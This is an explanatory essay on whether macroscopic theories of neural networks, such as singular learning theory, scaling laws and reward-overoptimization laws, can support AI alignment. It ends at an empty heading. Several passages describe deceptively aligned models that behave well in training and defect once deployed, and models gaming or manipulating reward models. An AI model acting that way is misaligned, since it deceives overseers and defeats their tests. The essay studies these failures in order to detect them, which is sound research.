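# Whether physics-style macroscopic theory of neural networks can serve alignment

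## Macroscopic theories, mechanisms and guarantees

Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models and image generators, trains neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Some researchers study these networks much as physicists study gases, through a few summary quantities that leave out nearly all of the detail, and hope that such a theory will help make AI systems safe. Others doubt it, because a summary can be reassuring even when it leaves out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

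### How training makes a network

The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, or weights. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections, they determine which output the network gives for each input. The loss is a single number that measures how badly those outputs fit the data. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps:

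θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each parameter, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, a network with one parameter w that multiplies its input might be trained on one example, in which the input 1 should give the output 2. With squared error, the loss is (w − 2)² and its slope is 2(w − 2). Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.4 and the next to 0.72, and the steps shrink as w approaches 2.

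In practice, training starts from random parameters and uses the examples in random order. The random seed, the number that initializes the random-number generator, determines both, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different parameters. The training distribution is the source of the examples, including how often each kind appears. Distribution shift is any difference between that source and the inputs the network receives later.

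Language models usually go through several rounds of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a token) across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, selected set of text, such as demonstrations of helpful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward may come from an automatic checker, as in mathematics, or from human preferences.

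Networks with the same low training loss can behave differently on new inputs. Suppose that in the training data, every harmful request contains a swear word and no harmless request does. A network that refuses harmful requests and a network that refuses requests with swear words both fit the data perfectly, but the second will comply with a harmful request that is politely worded.

The dispute comes partly from different definitions of alignment. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, define it as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses a stricter definition, which requires objectives and behaviour to stay acceptably compatible with human values under worst-case and adversarial conditions, and after distribution shift.

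A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an engineering assistant that avoids proposing a doomsday device during training but looks for a chance to propose one once the harm would be real. Training behaviour alone may not distinguish such a model from an aligned one.

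### Gases and networks

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Nobody can track them all, but an engineer doesn't need to. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure P, volume V, amount of gas n and temperature T, where R is a constant. Heating a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by 10 percent, wherever the individual molecules are. Physicists derive the law for an infinite number of particles, yet it accurately describes finite quantities of real gas. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point this out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they argue for a "learning mechanics" on the same pattern.

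A macroscopic theory of a network likewise predicts summary quantities of the network or its training and leaves out individual weights. The parameters correspond to molecules, and in place of pressure there are observables, quantities that researchers compute from the network. Observables include test loss, which averages over many examples, and sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves in its most curved direction. Simon and colleagues report that when a typical network trains by gradient descent on its full dataset, sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. With a learning rate of 0.01, one can therefore predict a sharpness of about 200 without knowing any individual weight.

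An engineer can ignore any single molecule in a litre of air, but perhaps not a small part of a network or its response to one unusual input. Much of the safety debate concerns this weakness in the comparison.

### Three distinctions that are easy to run together

A macroscopic description of a neural network uses summary quantities, while a mechanism-level description identifies the computation that particular parts of the network perform to produce a behaviour.

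A typical-case claim describes what happens on average, or with high probability, over data, seeds or inputs, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every input or model in a stated set. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), formal verification (mathematical proof about a system's behaviour) can provide worst-case guarantees, but it scales badly and needs assumptions about the environment. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events.

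It also matters whether the worst case is taken over models or over inputs. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* observes that gradient descent is not an adversary. So if dangerous models exist among all those that could survive training, the risk depends on how common they are. But an exceptional input can matter even if it is rare, because an attacker can search for it and a deceptive model can wait for it.

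Finally, claims differ in when they can be made. Predicting before training means using the data, architecture and settings to work out what a run will produce. Detecting afterwards means measuring something in an existing network, which may be a copy saved partway through training.

Mechanism-level explanations can be inexact, as research on circuits shows. A circuit is a small subnetwork proposed as the mechanism for one task. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a sentence like "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Earlier work had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

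Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested that circuit and three others that automated methods had found for the same task. They kept each circuit running and replaced the output of the rest of the model with an average. The circuits gave the same answer as the whole model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of those it got wrong. The test allowed only two names as answers, so when the model was wrong and a circuit disagreed with it, the circuit was right.

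An overall score hides this. On one test set, the model erred on 225 of 26,000 prompts. At that error rate, a circuit that matched 99.5 percent of the correct answers and only 14 percent of the errors would still agree with the model on about 98.8 percent of prompts. Zhang and colleagues recovered much of the missing computation by restoring 63 omitted pieces (particular heads at particular positions in the sentence). This raised the share of errors that the hand-built circuit reproduced from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, with almost no loss of agreement elsewhere.

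uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, had already found the same weakness by looking at the inputs on which a circuit did worst. The hand-built circuit for the naming task strayed furthest from the model on harmless sentences that mentioned a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for another task, completing a span of years, showed no significant failures of this kind. Even that is evidence from a sample of inputs, though, and falls short of a guarantee.

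A coarse description of a network can give a strict bound on its behavior. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than K times that distance. For a simple layered network, we can compute such a K by multiplying together the norms of the weight matrices, where each norm is the most that layer can stretch its input. For example, three layers with norms 2, 3 and 1.5 give K = 9. Changing any input by 0.01 then changes the output by at most 0.09, and calculating this bound requires no information about the weights beyond the three norms.

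A bound of this type can be too loose to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced such bounds while training transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2 percent accuracy on internet text, against 39.4 percent for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound grow to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to rule out anything of practical interest. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) hope for coarse descriptions with much tighter limits on the effects of the discarded detail.

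The timing of a claim does not depend on its level or its reach. An induction head is a mechanism, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) varied the context size, the amount of text the model sees at once, from 4 to 2,048 tokens and tracked when induction heads formed over a billion tokens of training. They never formed at context sizes of 4, 8 and 16. A regularity like this lets researchers forecast whether a mechanism will form before a run begins. Sharpness, by contrast, is a macroscopic quantity that researchers can measure in a network they already have.

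### The two positions

The case for a theory of training starts from how people align models in practice. Safety fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pre-training but with different examples, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same procedure as reinforcement learning on mathematics but with a different reward. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, concludes that alignment techniques are ordinary deep-learning techniques with different data.

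Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues build on that premise. Engineers choose the data, the data shape the network's internal structure through a process nobody directly controls, and that structure determines how the network behaves in new situations. Networks with equal loss can compute their answers in different ways, so good test results don't show which way a network has learned. Getting the right one requires knowing how data select among structures, and their leading candidate for explaining this is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's mathematics of Bayesian learning. The strongest version of their position is that choosing data without such a science is guesswork, however thorough the tests. It does not claim that averages are enough for safety. Simon and colleagues add that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

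Hoogland supports the argument with the history of steam power. After a boiler explosion at Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended better iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The thermodynamics that explained the engines came only later. This history is decent evidence that theory becomes useful once engineers push a technology beyond familiar conditions. It is weaker evidence about deception, because a boiler cannot behave differently during an inspection. Still, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, a survey entry on the field, lists the field's target as the worst case and includes catching deceptiveness early among its aims.

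The opposing argument is that an average barely reflects very rare failures, however severe, because it weights each failure by how often it happens. A system that fails once in a million uses will pass a test of 10,000 prompts 99 times out of 100, yet it will fail about 100 times over 100 million uses. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues from this kind of arithmetic that making individual failures rare does not solve the problem in practice. Navaie argues that the 0.1 percent of cases a system failed are more informative than its 99.9 percent score, because a safety claim has to exclude those cases. The Alignment Research Center adds that any feasible search for bad inputs may miss a deceptive model that seldom reveals its deception.

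These proposals all allow for some uncertainty. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls for a quantitative guarantee based on a model of the system's environment, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks one against the other. A sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification would qualify. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can rule out every failure of a general-purpose system. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without first finding an example of one, and regards mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of trained networks, as a plausible way to do this.

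Both positions could be right, since a science of training might be necessary for alignment even if averages are insufficient. They conflict when someone offers a macroscopic quantity as evidence that a particular model is safe. Average loss is poor evidence because rare failures barely change it. If ordinary inputs have a loss of 2 and a one-in-a-million input has a loss of 12, the average is 2.00001. A measure of internal structure might do better. If a model checks on every input whether it is still in training, the structure that performs the check could be detectable even on inputs where the bad behaviour never appears.

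## What the theories predict and what alignment needs to know

### Five kinds of evidence for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning is already emerging, and offer five kinds of evidence. One is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. A deep linear network, for example, only multiplies its input by one matrix after another, and it learns the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first. For two layers, with suitable starting weights and units of time, the learned coefficient a of a correlation of strength s grows as da/dt = 2a(s − a) (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). If a starts at 0.01, the network has half learned a correlation of strength 2 at time 1.3, and one of strength 1 at time 2.3.

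The limit of infinite width is another source of evidence, since networks are easier to analyse there. Infinitely wide networks come in two kinds, depending on how the starting weights shrink as the width grows. In "lazy" networks, internal representations barely change during training, and the mathematics reduces to that of a linear model. "Rich" networks learn new internal features, as real networks do, but are harder to analyse.

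Some summary quantities also follow simple empirical laws. Test loss falls as a power law in computing power, amount of data and network size. If loss were proportional to N^(−0.1), where N is the number of parameters, making a network ten times larger would always reduce its loss to about 79 percent of the previous value. Researchers find the exponents by fitting curves to experimental results, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict them.

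Theorists have a better explanation for why sharpness settles near 2/η. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature s, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. With η = 0.01, a curvature of 150 gives a factor of −0.5, so the steps overshoot the minimum but shrink, while a curvature of 210 gives −1.1, so the steps grow. Real losses are not perfect bowls, and the growing oscillations push the network towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness near 2/η, or 200 in this example.

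The fourth kind of evidence concerns training settings. Under the standard way of scaling a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Under an alternative, the maximal update parametrization, it stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune the learning rate on a narrow network, which takes less compute, and reuse it on a wide one. Finally, different systems often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce almost identical images from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more similar to those of vision models, although the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

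Most of this work aims to predict the average case accurately, and gives up rigorous bounds on the worst case. The reason is partly historical. Classical learning theory gave guarantees for simple models, but neural networks perform much better than those guarantees can explain.

Simon and colleagues hope the theory will make AI easier to regulate and give mechanistic interpretability firmer foundations. Researchers could use it to test common assumptions, such as that each concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity. They also think people will need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems rather than rely on the systems to monitor themselves.

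They concede, however, that learning mechanics is too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Many alignment questions belong to psychology, the level furthest from learning mechanics.

| Question | Best current answer |
|---|---|
| What test loss will a larger model reach? | A power law fitted to smaller models |
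| Which learning rate suits a wider network? | With the right scaling, the best rate for a narrow one |
| How sharp will the loss become? | About 2/η, for gradient descent on the full dataset |
| Which goal did the network learn? | No general method of prediction |
| What will it do on inputs unlike its training data? | Researchers mostly find out by watching |
| Is its good behaviour conditional, for example on being in training? | No established macroscopic law |

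The contrast suggests a plausible argument against relying on macroscopic theory for alignment, though its first premise is too strong. The premise is that the theory predicts only quantities that are functions of performance on the training distribution. Networks that are equal in these quantities can behave differently outside that distribution, and safety depends on the difference, so the argument concludes that the theory cannot predict what alignment needs to know.

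### Laws that reach beyond training performance

Sharpness is already an exception, because it is not a function of performance. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its correct output equals its input. For an input of 1, its loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the sharpness is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second. This difference doesn't help with safety, because the two networks behave identically.

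The laws for over-optimizing a reward model are a better counterexample. A reward model is a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Because the scores are an imperfect proxy for human preferences, pushing them too high can make the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers against a proxy, and tracked the gold score.

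One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far this moves the distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

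R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. Beyond that point, choosing among more answers gives worse results. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment up to n = 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which let the researchers predict the peak score.

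They attribute the decline mainly to answers that fall outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. So this macroscopic law describes a failure off the training distribution, where what developers reward differs from what they want.

The law has weaknesses as a safety tool. Fitting α and β requires gold scores, and the gold model is only a proxy for human judgement. The KL divergence is an average over prompts, so, as with average loss, a large change on very rare ones barely affects it. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. They also warn that the laws may break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the reward model, which the models they studied were not.

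Later work has mostly extended these laws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, in which GPT-4 judged which answers were better. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for a rise and fall than for one exact formula.

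Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the achievable gain depends on M, the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy. In their mathematical model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that with a KL budget of K, the average gain is at most

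σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the best of N normal draws beats the mean by at most about σ√(2 ln N) on average. More data therefore helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 40 percent. The formula also implies how hard to optimize, since K should grow roughly as ln(pM).

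Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. When the preference labels had no noise, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in that score, but a curve in ln M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers without training the model that wrote them.

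The theory explains the ceiling on the gain better than it explains the decline. The proof that the ceiling is nearly achievable uses an ideal proxy, whose average score equals the average gold reward, so optimizing it doesn't backfire on average. The theory also assumes normally distributed rewards, which puts the chance of an answer six standard deviations below the mean at about one in a billion, but real disasters may be more common. Aouad and colleagues cite a similar 2026 model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

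Macroscopic laws can predict more than performance on the training distribution, provided that researchers can measure the quantity they care about in some conditions and extrapolate to others. Deception is harder to predict because a model that behaves perfectly in every test gives researchers no data from which to extrapolate its behaviour after release.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still give different outputs on other inputs. Suppose all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and two networks are identical except for the output weight on a unit that computes max(0, x − 5). That weight is 100 in one network and 0 in the other. The unit outputs zero on all the training data, even after any small change to the weights, so the two networks have the same loss and sharpness. They also have the same value of any other quantity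 that depends only on the training loss near the current weights, including the local learning coefficient, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. But at x = 6 their outputs differ by 100.

Gradient descent would not build such a unit, because a unit that is inactive on all the training data receives no gradient. But ordinary training can produce the same kind of ambiguity. In an experiment Levine describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to move right instead. This is called goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

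Levine turns this example into an open mathematical problem. In this version, the game is one-dimensional and a two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play. The coin is at the right-hand end except in a fraction ε of training episodes, where its position is random. The problem is to calculate the probability, over random starting weights, that the trained network moves right when the coin is on its left. The training signal against moving right can be very weak. If the agent starts in the middle and ε is 1 percent, always moving right is wrong in only about 0.5 percent of episodes.

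Mathematicians already know the answer for linear policies. It depends on how the inputs encode the situation, not on the starting weights. For example, a policy could have two inputs, a constant 1 and a signal that equals c when the coin is on the right and −c when it is on the left. The agent moves right if the weighted sum of these inputs is positive. If the coin is always on the right during training, every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of (1, c) to the weights. With the usual logistic loss, these additions eventually become much larger than the starting weights. If the coin is then on the left, the weighted sum is proportional to 1 − c². With c = 0.5 the agent moves right, away from the coin, and with c = 2 it moves left, towards it. The training loss approaches zero in both cases.

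According to Levine, the result extends to infinitely wide networks under further assumptions, but the problem is unsolved for finite networks, even those of width two. So in very simple cases, a macroscopic theory can predict which goal a network learns. The prediction is based on the data and how training works, and the final loss would not have been enough to make it.

Looking at the weights may not settle the question either. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) points out that many parameter settings of a neural network compute the same function, so a parameter has no unique role. He concludes that checking the parameters cannot show whether a model has learned what its designer intended. This is right about weights taken one at a time, because in the network that multiplies by a and then b, we cannot tell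 what the network computes from a = 10 without also knowing b. The argument is less convincing against interpretability in general, because the product ab has a definite meaning and researchers can study the joint effect of many weights.

Safety depends on such differences in general-purpose models, which constantly face new situations, and in models that behave well only under certain conditions, but not in every system. An agent that always moves right, for example, is harmless if the coin never moves. A model can also do damage on familiar inputs, for instance by competently helping with a dangerous task. Loss forecasts might give some warning of this, since they are relevant to how capable the next model will be. But Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that engineers can aim for a particular test loss without knowing which capabilities will come with it.

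### Predicting structure instead of performance

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that performance does not determine behaviour in new situations, so they want a theory of internal structure. Some evidence supports the idea that data shapes this structure. Deep linear networks learn strong correlations before weak ones, and small language models learn which word tends to follow which before they learn longer phrases and nested brackets.

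The same idea explains their worry about alignment. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a shortcut that works in nearly all training cases may be much simpler. If training favours simple solutions, it could produce the shortcut even when the aligned behaviour fits the data best. They present this as a proof of concept from Bayesian theory, which may not describe gradient descent. They also cite research showing that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which suggests it changes models only superficially.

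The link from structure to behaviour is harder to turn into a theory. A network's weights and its complete computation each determine its output for every input, but a macroscopic theory needs a much shorter summary that still distinguishes a network that learned "go to the coin" from one that learned "move right". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between structure and generalization still needs a mathematical account. They also accept that the understanding needed for safety may be unattainable, which is why some critics would focus on deployment safeguards and policy instead.

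Like Hoogland, they use the steam engine to argue that the effort is worthwhile. The safety of steam engines came to depend on thermodynamics as engineers raised their pressure and temperature. They see the same pattern in later technologies, up to nuclear reactors, and expect advanced AI to push the world into similarly unfamiliar conditions.

Even if trial and error stops being enough for AI, a macroscopic theory may not provide what is missing, because boilers and reactors suit such theories unusually well. A boiler bursts when the pressure exceeds its strength, and pressure is something the theory describes and a gauge can measure. A reactor's power grows when each fission causes more than one further fission on average, so that average serves as a warning sign. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for neural networks, with a known threshold above which a model becomes deceptive.

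Boilers are also easier to test than networks. A boiler that holds at twice its working pressure will almost certainly hold at its working pressure, even if it has a weak rivet. Inputs to a network can't be ranked from mild to severe in this way, and an agent that gets through difficult levels can still fail when someone moves the coin.

The steam-engine argument therefore supports looking for a quantity that would do for networks what pressure does for boilers, but it does not show that one exists. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss the local learning coefficient as a candidate, which is lower for simpler solutions. A low value would not be reassuring by itself, because the simpler solution in their example is the misaligned one.

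## How singular learning theory measures a trained network

Singular learning theory describes how quickly good weight settings become scarce as the standard for "good" rises. The learning coefficient measures this rate and replaces the parameter count that classical statistics uses to measure complexity. Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian learning, which considers every possible weight setting and weighs each by how well it has predicted the data. Gradient descent ends with a single setting, so applying the theory to real networks requires a further step that nobody has fully justified.

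### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks break both. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function whenever ab is the same, so doubling a and halving b doesn't change the function. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change it either. Other redundancies exist only at particular weights. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. These redundancies are more interesting because they differ from one solution to another. A solution that needs only a few of the units leaves the weights of the others freer to vary.

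### How fast good settings become scarce

Suppose the network with weights a and b should output 0 for every input, and both weights lie between −1 and 1. The network's squared error on an input of 1 is K = a²b², which is zero along both axes. A regular model with two parameters might have the loss K = a² + b², which is zero only at the origin.

We can compare them by measuring the area of the settings whose loss is at most a tolerance ε. For the bowl, this is a circle of area πε. For the network, the condition is |ab| ≤ √ε, and integrating gives an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

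| Tolerance ε | Area for a²b² | Area for a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.0314 |
| 0.0001 | 0.224 | 0.000314 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0316 | 0.00000314 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, so does the area for the bowl, while the area for the network falls only by a factor of six or seven. Watanabe proved that, as ε approaches zero, the volume of near-optimal parameters always follows the same kind of law:

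V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

Here λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called the multiplicity, and c is a constant. The bowl has λ = 1 and m = 1, and the network has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A regular model with d parameters always has λ = d/2. A singular model can have a much lower λ, which means near-optimal settings are more plentiful.

In principle, mathematicians can calculate λ by changing coordinates so that K becomes a product of even powers, such as u^(2k), times a factor that never vanishes. If the change of coordinates stretches volume in proportion to u^h, the coordinate u contributes (h + 1)/(2k). λ is the smallest contribution, and m is the number of coordinates that contribute that amount. The loss a²b² already has the right form, so each coordinate contributes 1/2. For the bowl, substituting a = u and b = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and stretches volume by u, so λ =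 (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist, but finding them is feasible only for small models.

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, applies the same law to a neighbourhood of one particular solution. Halving a small tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of about 2^λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the smaller region, so an LLC of 50 means about 50 more bits. They also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave the LLC unchanged. Such changes can alter sharpness. In the two-weight network that should copy its input, sharpness was about 50 times higher at one perfect setting than at another, but the LLC is 1/2 at both.

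Exact LLC values are rare for networks with nonlinear units. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives some for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With d inputs and p outputs, each hidden unit has d + p weights, but one is redundant because the weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. For weights in general position, each unit therefore adds (d + p − 1)/2 to the LLC. With 14 inputs and 7 outputs, each unit adds 10, slightly less than the 10.5 it would add in a regular model.

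The gap between the LLC and the coefficient of a regular model of the same size widens once the network has more units than it needs to represent every function of its type. In this example, the LLC stops rising at 37 units, where it reaches 367.5. A network with 100 units has 2,100 weights and still has an LLC of 367.5, whereas a regular model of that size would have a coefficient of 1,050.

### From volume to free energy

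A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution over parameters that reflects what seemed plausible before seeing any data. After n examples, a setting whose loss exceeds the minimum by K has roughly e^(−nK) times the weight of an optimal one. This is negligible when K is much larger than 1/n. The total weight of a region is therefore roughly the volume of settings with K below 1/n, which the volume law puts at c n^(−λ) (ln n)^(m−1). Taking minus the logarithm, and adding the loss of the best parameters, gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy:

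F_n = nL_n + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + remainder

L_n is the average loss of the best parameters on the n examples, and the remainder is random but stays bounded as n grows. A region with lower free energy has more posterior weight. With 10,000 examples, the tolerance that matters is about 0.0001. If the two losses in the table belonged to competing regions of one model, the region with loss a²b² would have roughly 700 times the posterior weight of the bowl, even though the best fit is equally good in both.

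Watanabe also proved that λ controls generalization. Suppose the learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, and G_n is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the true distribution. On average,

G_n ≈ λ/n

For example, with 100 million training examples, a regular model with a million parameters has an expected error of 0.005, while a singular model of the same size with λ = 5,000 has an expected error of 0.00005. A model can therefore have a huge number of parameters without the high error that classical theory would predict from that number.

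Both results assume that the examples are independent and come from one source, and that the loss is a very smooth (analytic) function of the parameters. They also require a technical condition on how much the loss varies between examples. This condition holds if some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data. G_n measures error on new examples from the same source, so a low λ guarantees nothing about what a coin-collecting agent will do after someone moves the coin.

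### Simple solutions against accurate ones

The free-energy formula applies to separate regions of weight space too, so it can describe a contest between two kinds of solution. Let region A contain a simple solution and region B a more complex one with lower loss. Ignoring the smaller terms,

F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) − (λ_B − λ_A) ln n

The simple solution's total extra loss grows in proportion to n, the number of training examples, while its advantage in complexity grows only with the logarithm of n. If the loss gap is 0.001 per example and the LLC gap is 50, the posterior gives more weight to the simple solution as long as 0.001n is less than 50 ln n, which holds until n reaches about 671,000.

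The posterior shifts abruptly from the simple solution to the complex one, which makes this a phase transition. At 100,000 examples the odds favour the simple solution by more than 10²⁰⁰ to 1, and at a million they favour the complex one by more than 10¹³⁰ to 1. Just 1 percent past the crossover, the odds are about 500 to 1 in favour of the complex solution. The crossover's exact position is uncertain because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If those terms favoured the simple solution by 100, the crossover would move to about 778,000 examples.

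Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues base their worry about misaligned shortcuts on this contest, where the shortcut is the simple solution and the intended behaviour is the complex one. In this example, more data eventually favours the intended behaviour because the shortcut has a higher loss. If the two losses were equal, as they are when the coin is always at the right-hand end, the shortcut's odds would keep growing in proportion to n⁵⁰.

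### Measuring the coefficient by adding noise

For a large network, researchers have to estimate the LLC. Lau and colleagues do this by perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. They use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

θ_new = θ − (s/2)[nβ∇L_n(θ) + γ(θ − θ*)] + noise

Here θ* is the trained network, s is the step size, and the noise has variance s. The gradient, which in practice comes from a small batch of examples, pulls the weights towards lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards θ*. After many steps, the estimate is

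λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*)

With n = 10,000 and Lau and colleagues' choice of β = 1/ln n, nβ is about 1,086. If the trained network has a loss of 0.50 and the samples average 0.52, the estimated LLC is about 22.

The formula works because of the volume law. When m = 1, a sampler that follows the law has an average excess loss of λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The same relation appears in physics, where each degree of freedom of a simple system has an average energy proportional to the temperature. In a bowl-shaped loss, each weight contributes 1/2 to λ.

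The constant β is an inverse temperature. Ordinary Bayesian updating has β = 1, and the recommended setting at n = 10,000 is a temperature about nine times higher. This setting makes the average of nL_n match the free energy to leading order, but the estimate still has a random error that scales with √(λ/(2 ln n)). That factor is about 1.3 for λ = 50 and a million examples, and halving it would take about 10²⁴ examples.

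The sampling temperature also determines which features of the loss affect the estimate. Take a single weight w with loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². Very close to zero the second term dominates, so the true LLC is 1/2. But at nβ = 1,086, the samples typically reach about w = 0.1, where the first term is 100 times larger than the second, so the estimate is close to 1/4. The estimate approaches 1/2 only when the temperature is low enough that nβ is well above 10⁸.

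If the localization strength γ is too large, the sampler hardly moves and the network looks simpler than it is. For example, suppose the loss pulls a single weight toward a bowl-shaped minimum with strength 1,000, and the LLC is 1/2. The expected estimate is ½ × 1,000/(1,000 + γ), which gives 0.495 for γ = 10, 0.25 for γ = 1,000 and 0.005 for γ = 100,000. If γ is too small, the sampler can move to other solutions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the coefficient of an area is the smallest of the local coefficients within it, so a wide search can return the value of a simpler solution nearby. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) therefore recommends a range wide enough to capture the volume around one minimum but narrow enough to exclude others. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can check by inspection whether the range meets this condition.

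Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi had worked out the true coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. They then applied it to ResNet-18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. Raising the learning rate, shrinking the batches or adding momentum to the optimizer lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so the estimate can distinguish networks that have the same training loss. When the true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues rely only on comparisons between similar models. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that under suitable conditions on γ, the coefficient of the localized posterior equals the LLC.

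### Does a low coefficient explain generalization?

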